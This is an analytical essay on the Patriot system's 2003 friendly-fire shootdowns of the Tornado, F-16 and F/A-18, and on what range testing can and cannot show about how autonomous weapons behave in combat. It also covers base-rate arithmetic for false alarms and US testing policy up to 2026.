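The 2002 operational test of the next version was narrower in that the Army could test only one battery at a time, because it had only one simulator of the necessary type. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, acknowledged this limit in *Phased Array Tracking Radar Interception on Target (PATRIOT)/Medium Extended Air Defense System*. In the live firings, three of the seven new PAC-3 missiles failed to launch, according to FlightGlobal's *Overcoming recent test failures will be crucial to US ballistic missile defence*.

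Large exercises gave the Army a better idea of the risk to its own side. During the 1988 exercise Green Flag, the organisers jammed radios and the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft. When friendly fighters strayed into the missile zones, Patriot batteries "fired" on them half the time. With identification working again, the rate fell to 6 per cent. UPI reports that the National Research Council called the results of a 1993 exercise "disturbing". The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and again in simulated engagements in April 2002, less than a year before the war.

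### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait. The pilot and navigator died instantly. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired.

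Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its programmers had set broad criteria to cover many such missiles from around the world, and a jet coming down to land also met those criteria. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

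In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar sends a coded signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies. The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied during the mission. Its power supply had most likely failed without setting off a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although they would hardly have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF had lost power.

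The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw less of the air traffic around it. In its report on a later American review, SpaceNews used "autonomy" to mean how much the Patriot system did without its operators. The battery that shot down the Tornado was autonomous in the board's sense, but its crew still launched the missile.

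US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

About two days later, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to his jet. He assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile that disabled it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. A television reporter with the battery, quoted in the AI Incident Database, said everybody there thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. According to a Washington Post report relayed by UPI, the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode. If so, the battery may have been a real danger to the pilot, even though it was not Iraqi.

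After the Tornado's loss, a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had changed the Patriot's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile. If the new rules dealt only with anti-radiation missiles, they would not have protected an aircraft the system classified as a ballistic missile.

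White was killed six seconds after he radioed that he could see two missiles. Someone could have used the hold-fire command in that time only if they already suspected a mistake, but two batteries had just made the same mistake. White's father pointed out that his son was flying with his squadron commander, whose aircraft had its own IFF, so a fault in one aircraft's equipment does not easily explain the error.

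| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, about 25 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Battery took it for an anti-radiation missile | Battery tracked it as a target; pilot took the battery for an Iraqi one | Batteries took it for a ballistic missile |
| Firing mode | Crew decided to launch | Reportedly automatic, with the crew under cover | Unclear |
| Time | About one minute for the crew | Unknown | Six seconds from the pilot's call to his death |
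| Deaths | 2 | None reported | 1 |

The F/A-18 investigation found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not specify which ones. The finding suggests that people took some part in the launch, contrary to early speculation that the system had fired by itself.

### When most alarms are false

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the campaign. It put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to one enemy missile, though its counts give about 4,600. At that ratio, most of the alarms from even a very accurate system can be false.

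The share of alarms that are false is

F × e / (F × e + M × d)

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance that the system takes one of them for a missile, M is the number of real missiles, and d is the chance that the system recognises a real one. Suppose that it recognises every missile, so that d is 1, and misclassifies one friendly flight in 1,000. It then raises 41,000 × 0.001 = 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and 41 of the 50 alarms, or 82 per cent, are false.

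| Error rate per friendly flight | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

The Army had little chance of noticing such error rates on the range. At one error in 1,000, it would have to run all 28 friendly passes planned for 1996 about 36 times to expect a single false alarm.

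The error rates in the table are invented, but the war gives a rough check on them. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. They also engaged nine missiles, so two of the 11 known engagements, 18 per cent, were against their own side. The true rate of misclassification per flight could be higher than one in 20,500, because crews may have rejected some false alarms and many flights never came near a battery. But several batteries could detect the same aircraft. With about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there were up to 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and the error rate per chance was very low.

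The arithmetic is worse for anti-radiation missiles. Aircraft normally launch these missiles, and Central Command said that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. M was therefore apparently zero, which would make every such alarm false, however low the error rate. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. Commanders could not be sure on the third or fourth night that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground, but they had reason to think an air attack unlikely.

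Firing can be right even when a high share of alarms are false. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people, a jet carries two, and 82 per cent of alarms are false. Holding fire would then lead to 3.6 deaths on average (18 per cent of 20), and firing would lead to 1.64 (82 per cent of two). The crew needs further evidence to distinguish jets from missiles before firing.

IFF should have provided that evidence. In Green Flag it cut the rate of mistaken shots to about an eighth, and a similar improvement would reduce 41 false alarms to about five. But a second check helps only if it can catch the errors of the first. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because the jet gave no IFF reply, so the Patriot crew learned little new when it sent the signal and got no reply either. The agreement of two batteries about the F/A-18 may also have been weak evidence, as is agreement between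 two termination computers that run the same software.

Crews can also guard against mistaken shots by waiting before they fire. A study presented in 1995 found that friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile aircraft stayed off them for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing would cut mistaken shots at friendly aircraft by 86 per cent without letting more enemy aircraft through. That finding concerned aircraft, however, and a crew facing a supposed anti-radiation missile has only about a minute in total. If the missile is real, a crew that waits the full minute may be killed. Waiting for part of that minute might still have saved the Tornado if its path had changed soon enough.

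### From three batteries to sixty

Heavy air traffic created more chances for error and made an error more likely each time. White wrote home that he would change radio frequencies and air controllers 12 times on the way to a target. The National Research Council had warned in 1996 that every such handover makes an aircraft more vulnerable to friendly fire.

The war also brought together far more batteries than the 1996 plan, which used three, or the 2002 simulator, which could handle one. The coalition deployed about 60 in Iraq and neighbouring countries. According to the television report in the AI Incident Database, crews saw "spurious" ballistic missiles on their screens, some of which did not exist. It is uncertain how far interference between batteries caused this. Testing one battery at a time cannot show such interference, or what a crew does when a nearby battery reports the same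 false target.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Some causes were mundane. For example, crews had a history of kicking Patriot's IFF processor, which sits at the base of the radar panel, and the Army asked them in a maintenance leaflet to keep their feet away.

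The 1996 plan connected the batteries on the range to a battalion headquarters, a Marine air-control unit and a Navy radar aircraft, and staff tested the data links with live aircraft before each mission. But the Board found that a battery in Iraq could be "very much alone". Its main connection was to its battalion, and even that was sometimes weak.

Crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This training is sensible for a large missile attack, because people cannot examine dozens of fast targets one by one, and it matched what crews saw in tests, where most targets were hostile. In Iraq the habit was dangerous, and the British board noted that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not false alarms.

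The broad criteria and the failed IFF seem to have mattered most in the Tornado case, because they would have produced the alarm even in an almost empty sky. The Patriot crew's isolation and training made it less likely that anyone would question the alarm. The F/A-18 case is harder to assess without the full investigation.

### Were the tests at fault?

Patriot did well at its main job, intercepting ballistic missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the Defense Science Board considered the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The confirmation from other sensors is important because the Pentagon claimed 41 successes against 42 Scud missiles after the 1991 Gulf War, and government auditors later put the rate closer to 9 per cent. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower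 than the Scuds and did not break up in flight.

In one respect the system did better in the war than in testing. Army doctrine calls for firing two missiles in quick succession at a ballistic missile. The PAC-3 never managed this in its operational test, but DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* records that it did so successfully against two missiles in Iraq.

There is a good argument that training and procedure failed more than testing did. Lieutenant General Dan McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, said that tactical discipline mattered far more than technology in preventing such deaths. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing on lessons from the war found that some air-defence skills had "atrophied" and recommended identifying aircraft by procedure, such as by agreed routes. The finding that soldiers broke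 launch procedures before the F/A-18 was shot down also supports this argument. Patriots did not fire on any allied aircraft in 1991, when they were reportedly under "weapons hold", which forbids firing except in self-defence or on a specific order.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed it was defending itself, and weapons hold allows firing in self-defence. The crew was fully trained and followed its rules, so better discipline would not have prevented the shot. The British board faulted the rules, the criteria in the computer, the training and the air routes, which planners had drawn up without enough regard for where the batteries were.

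Exercises from 1988 to 2002 had shown that Patriots would shoot at friendly aircraft. The formal tests before fielding mainly measured whether the system could defeat an enemy, and the Army could approve the upgrade without first determining how often it would attack friendly aircraft. The people who approved Patriot and those who wrote its rules had the exercise results but did too little about them.

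The Defense Science Board wanted more control for operators, a repaired Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, DOT&E called for simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". It also wanted tests in joint exercises with many types of aircraft. In its report for 2007, DOT&E found that Patriot worked markedly better with other forces' systems than in 2002, but the Army had still not resolved the recommendation about joint exercises.

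## What range results can show about behaviour in combat

Formal tests of the Patriot air defence system hardly measured how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Even a perfect safety record on a range can leave such error rates unknown, because range safety measures protect people whether or not the weapon behaves correctly.

### Misbehaviour and the failure of the fallback

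Harm on a range normally takes two failures. The vehicle has to misbehave, and the fallback, such as a flight termination system, has to fail to stop it. Suppose that a vehicle misbehaves on 1 per cent of flights and that the fallback fails 0.1 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both on one flight is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Without the fallback, the same unmodified vehicle goes wrong with nothing to stop it once in 100 flights, so the danger is a thousand times greater.

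An accident record is therefore very weak evidence about the vehicle. The table gives the chance that a range completes 1,000 flights without an escape, which is a flight where the vehicle misbehaves and the fallback also fails.

| Flights on which the vehicle misbehaves | Expected number in 1,000 flights | Chance of no escape in 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 99% |
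| 10% | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 500 | 61% |

A vehicle that misbehaves on half its flights would probably still have a clean record. The middle column distinguishes the vehicles much better. Anyone predicting behaviour in combat would do better to ask how often the range safety officer, the safety pilot or a monitor had to step in.

The 0.1 per cent is also optimistic, because it covers only equipment failures and not errors in tracking or human decisions. Agte and colleagues note that termination components must have a reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence, which would take 2,995 firings without a failure to show by testing alone. If the tracking misses the problem 1 per cent of the time and the officer acts too late 2 per cent of the time, the whole fallback works about 97 per cent of the time (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98), and escapes happen about once in 3,250 flights.

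The multiplication also makes the range look safer than it is if one fault, such as a false position, can cause both failures.

### What 300 clean flights show

Suppose that a team does count every misbehaviour, including those the fallback stopped, and finds none in 300 flights. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a run would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true rate of misbehaviour were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 300 flights would be just under 5 per cent. A team that sees none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 flights are too few to show it. One misbehaviour would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and two would raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

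An upper bound of one per cent on the rate of misbehaviour is good for a prototype but poor for a weapon in mass use, because an army that fires 10,000 of them could see 100 misbehave. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean flights.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those the team tested, in roughly the same proportions. Suppose that nine-tenths of the attacks in a war take place in such conditions and one-tenth in conditions that nobody tried. The overall rate of misbehaviour is then

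0.9 × a + 0.1 × b

where a is the rate in familiar conditions and b the rate in unfamiliar ones. The 300 flights keep a below about 1 per cent but put no limit on b. In the worst case b is 100 per cent, and the weapon misbehaves in 10.9 per cent of its attacks. A million more clean flights of the same kind would lower that figure only to 10 per cent.

The team could spread its flights over more conditions, but it would then know less about each. If it makes ten flights in each of 30 conditions, the bound for each condition, based on those ten flights alone, is 26 per cent. It can claim more only if success in one condition is evidence about the others. A change of wind probably does not affect how software recognises a lorry, but a change from desert to forest might.

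Software updates divide the evidence in a similar way. If the team changes the software every 50 flights, the newest version has at most 50 flights, and the bound for it is 5.8 per cent at best. Earlier flights still provide some evidence about the new version if the engineers changed one small part and can show that the rest is unaffected. They provide less after retraining. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) warns that several training runs on the same data may produce different models.

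### How a test differs from an attack

The tested weapon also differs slightly from the one used in combat. Engineers add a module with the telemetry and termination equipment, and on a small missile with no spare room, they may have to put it where the warhead would go. They can match the warhead's weight and balance, but the flight then provides no evidence about the warhead itself. According to Agte and colleagues, a failure in any part of the added equipment either prevents the launch or will probably end the flight. Completed test flights therefore come from days when all of that equipment worked, which is a favourable sample of conditions.

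| | On the range | In combat | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Cleared ground and airspace | Civilians, friendly forces, other traffic | Attacks on the wrong object |
| Targets | Staff know where each one is | Crews may not know what is there | Errors that only a comparison with the truth reveals |
| Radio and navigation | Protected frequencies | Jamming and false signals | Behaviour without a link or a true position |
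| Opponent | Follows the test plan | Looks for weaknesses and adapts | Failures that somebody causes on purpose |

Clearing the area protects people but also removes most chances for the weapon to choose the wrong target. A drone that attacks any vehicle it finds would score 100 out of 100 in tests where it has to find and hit a military lorry and the lorry is the only vehicle for miles. In a street with one military lorry and nine other vehicles, the same drone would pick the wrong one nine times out of ten. The tests would have measured its ability to find and hit a vehicle, but not to tell vehicles apart. Testers can fix this by adding dummy ambulances and empty buses, which costs money but endangers nobody.

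An adaptive enemy is harder to imitate. Suppose a weapon fails only when a certain kind of netting covers part of the scene, which happens in one test out of 100. The testers correctly report a failure rate of 1 per cent. An enemy who notices the effect can hang netting everywhere, and the rate rises to 100 per cent without any new fault in the weapon. The enemy needs to find the weakness only once, because every weapon with the same software has it.

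### Flights with an unknown ending

Terminating a flight protects people, but it also means nobody finds out what the vehicle would have done next. Suppose that a team makes 300 flights, the range safety officer ends 12 of them, and the other 288 finish without harm. If the team dropped the 12 flights and reported an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the rate of harm from the rest, it would leave out the cases that matter most in war, because the officer ended the flights that looked most dangerous.

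The weapon's harmful error rate in the test was between zero, if none of the 12 terminated flights would have ended badly, and 4 per cent, if all of them would have. The flight records alone may not show which figure is closer to the truth. A cautious officer widens this range by terminating more sound flights, such as the first Electron rocket's.

Engineers can recover part of the missing information by running a simulation many times from the vehicle's last recorded state. This works reasonably well for a stuck control surface but badly for an unexplained software fault, because a simulation that lacks the fault will show the vehicle recovering.

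Range staff can also wait longer before ending a flight if there is enough empty ground. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the Pentagon should broaden its test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failure puts money and operations at risk but poses a different risk to human life than a failure of a crewed aircraft. One way to apply this would be to let more drones crash in the desert and record how they crash. To study target choice, testers can let an unarmed drone dive on the wrong dummy and record the mistake instead of interrupting the test.

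The problem is smaller for a run-time monitor that stays on the weapon in combat. When the monitor takes over during a test, its action is part of how the weapon would behave in combat, but any help a safety pilot gives afterwards is not.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both must go through realistic testing that provides "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected against adaptive enemies who use practicable countermeasures.

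The directive also contains a combat rule that somewhat resembles flight termination. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other relevant limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing. For example, a loitering munition might have permission to search a five-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If it has found nothing by then, it must break off or request input. If jamming has cut the link, it can't request input, so it must break off.

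This rule ends the attack but does not require the weapon to be destroyed. It is weaker than a range's protection in two ways. The directive does not require a separate device to enforce the time and area limits, so the software that chooses targets might also enforce them. The limits also would not stop a munition from hitting an ambulance within the permitted time and area.

Scharre (2023), a vice president of CNAS, compared this text with the previous edition (2012). The limit on area was new, since the old wording covered only time. He also noticed that testing once had to "ensure" these results and now has to provide sufficient confidence in them, which he called a softer requirement. The new wording is arguably more realistic, because no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will behave. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient" numerically, and it sets no figure for the weapon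 comparable to the 0.999 reliability required of the termination receiver it carries. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

It would be hard to set a number for the acceptable rate of unintended engagements because the Department of Defense directive defines failure very broadly. Causes can include jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The definition adds that minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Range staff can always cancel a test, but a weapon that never attacks is useless to an army. The aim under the directive is therefore an acceptable rate of unintended engagements, which somebody has to set.

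Many autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exemptions cover operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles, or uncrewed craft against objects rather than people. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

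An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. The drafters evidently did not expect the evidence to hold in every war. After the first operational test, engineers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the weapon's owners must watch for changes in its environment that call for more tests.

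These rules are in tension with another requirement. Before fielding, testers have to show that the team can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The team also needs to make quick changes against an enemy who adapts, but each change leaves it with fewer flights on the current version. The directive addresses this by requiring the team to test each new operating state and use simulation whenever feasible, so the value of the evidence depends heavily on the simulation.

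### The gap in the test manual

DoD Manual 5000.101 turns the directive's general demands into procedures for operational testing. Testers must keep a set of data that the developers never see, including "out-of-distribution" examples, which are unlike those in the training data. They may judge a test's adequacy by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will operate. Simulation must cover rare and dangerous conditions. Testers must also attack the system, for instance with corrupted data or inputs designed to deceive it.

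The Department of Defense also wants testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. Such a test might have exposed the trouble on Chancellorsville.

Once a system is in the field, testers support monitoring that can include automatic alerts, a way to disengage the system, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. They should also be able to detect data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters. If an army trains software on pictures of summer fields and then fights into the winter, the pictures the software receives will change even if the enemy does nothing new.

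However, the manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, much as the X-62A's dogfighting software did. The drafters concentrated on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, because its test methods are the most mature. They plan to add the other kinds as test methods for them mature. A weapon that relies on reinforcement learning must still satisfy the directive, so its testers have to meet that requirement without the manual's procedures.

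Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers developmental testing, which engineers do while they are still designing and correcting a system, before the operational tests in the manual. A companion guidebook from the Department of Defense (September 2025) covers autonomous systems and includes a section on the directive. The office responsible for this work acknowledges on the Department of Defense web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

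### Policy changes in 2026

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive. After that, the Pentagon must review it every year. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than rewriting them. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 edition in August. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public text.

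Responsibility for operational testing is also shifting. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, sets standards for testing autonomous weapons under the directive and approves the test plans of major programmes. On 30 September 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a joint task force as the body for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests, but the House had not adopted the provision. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had issued further guidance.

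This arrangement is sensible in that the people who will use the weapons know the conditions of war better than a separate test office does, and can report what they learn directly to the manufacturers. But the same organisation would deploy the weapons and judge whether they are ready. Ranges avoid this kind of conflict of interest by keeping the decision to terminate away from the company that built the vehicle. Much will depend on how closely DOT&E can follow the task force's tests, since its role rests partly on federal law, which a memorandum cannot change.

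Another Pentagon memorandum, on counter-drone weapons and signed two days before the one on Agincourt, relies more explicitly on earlier results. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its terms. When one service has cleared a component, use or test result, others facing the same threat must use that documentation to speed up their own approval. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay.

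Repeating a test of the same equipment in the same conditions often wastes time, and a base is in danger while it has no protection against drones. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. Drone test teams have to reassess the hazards at each new range, and a gun that is safe to fire at drones over a desert base may not be safe beside an airport.

### Can the evidence carry over?

Those who trust test evidence can build their case in stages, without claiming that 300 flights on a range represent a war. A team first uses simulation to predict what the weapon will do in a condition the weapon has never met, then tests that condition on the range. If the prediction is right, the team has learned something about both the weapon and its own ability to predict. After 30 correct predictions in 30 new conditions, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that its predictions would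 be wrong in no more than about 10 per cent of further conditions drawn in the same way. Large exercises can add friendly aircraft, jamming and crews from several services.

The next stage of testing can take place in the war itself, with the software unable to attack anything. While people choose the targets, the software records which ones it would have chosen. This exposes it to real streets, weather and camouflage. If analysts later review 300 of its choices and find no wrong targets, they have the same 1 per cent bound on the error rate as before, but from combat data.

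Commanders can also make the war more like the tests by restricting where they use the weapon. In the earlier example, with one-tenth of attacks in unfamiliar conditions, the worst-case error rate was 10.9 per cent. If commanders hold the weapon back from nine out of ten of those attacks, the rate falls to about 2 per cent. A weapon that fires only at fast objects over open sea needs much less evidence than one that searches a town. This is the best argument for transfer because it does not depend on foreseeing everything that might happen in a war. However, commanders must keep to the limits even when they are losing and are most tempted to ignore them.

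Opponents of this reasoning can accept the arithmetic but reject the assumption that conditions are drawn from a fixed set. An enemy who has seen the weapon chooses conditions in which it does badly. Thirty correct predictions about conditions the testers thought of provide little evidence about a condition an enemy invents to defeat the weapon. Background recording has the same weakness, because nobody tries to deceive software that is not yet attacking anyone. The enemy begins to adapt only after the recordings have ended. The owner then has to update the weapon, which makes the old results less useful just when the enemy is learning most quickly.

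Data from monitoring in combat are also incomplete. On a range, staff know when the weapon has hit the wrong lorry. In war, the lorry is a burnt wreck behind enemy lines, and an operator may report the attack as a success. If analysts discover only half of the mistakes, 300 attacks without a known error put an upper limit of about 2 per cent on the true error rate, instead of 1 per cent. Monitoring also detects a fault only after it has occurred in an attack with a live warhead. A fault that occurs in 1 per cent of attacks has a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 300.

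The same objection can be made about ordinary weapons and soldiers. Enemies have always adapted to new weapons, yet armies still learn something from testing rifles and torpedoes. Soldiers also meet situations that their training left out, and they too attack the wrong people. The fair comparison is between the autonomous weapon and whatever the army would use instead. Even so, a soldier who sees something strange can hesitate and ask, while a trained network may classify an image confidently even when it resembles nothing in its training data. A thousand drones running the same program are also more likely to make the same mistake than a thousand soldiers are.

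Range results probably predict combat behaviour better for some parts of a weapon than for others. Air and gravity are the same in a war as on a range, so evidence about engines, structure and flight control should carry over fairly well, apart from the effects of damage and jamming. There is much less reason to expect this of evidence about target selection, which depends on what else is nearby and on how the enemy tries to confuse the weapon. Patriot's record in the 2003 war fits this pattern, since it intercepted ballistic missiles well but identified friendly aircraft badly. One weapon's record in one war cannot prove the general pattern, but it does show that success at one task is poor evidence of success at another.

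Better tests could narrow the dispute. An independent team could test the weapon in conditions kept secret from its developers, and give a mock enemy team time and money to defeat it. Suppose the weapon chooses wrongly in 1 per cent of familiar cases, 1.5 per cent of the hidden ones and 2 per cent of those the mock enemy designed. This would be good evidence that range results carry over to combat, especially if the developers had predicted the figures and the next software version gave similar ones. If the rates were 1, 15 and 60 per cent, the low error rate in familiar cases would be weak evidence of how the weapon would behave in combat.

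Records from war could provide a harder test, if investigators with no stake in the weapon checked a random sample of its attacks against what was there. A steady error rate over a long campaign would weaken the sceptics' case, while a rate that climbed each time the enemy changed tactics, or a series of faults that no tester had anticipated, would strengthen it. CNAS cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations, so the investigators would have to count the wrong targets themselves instead of relying on the software's own accuracy score. Outsiders may not see such figures for a long time.
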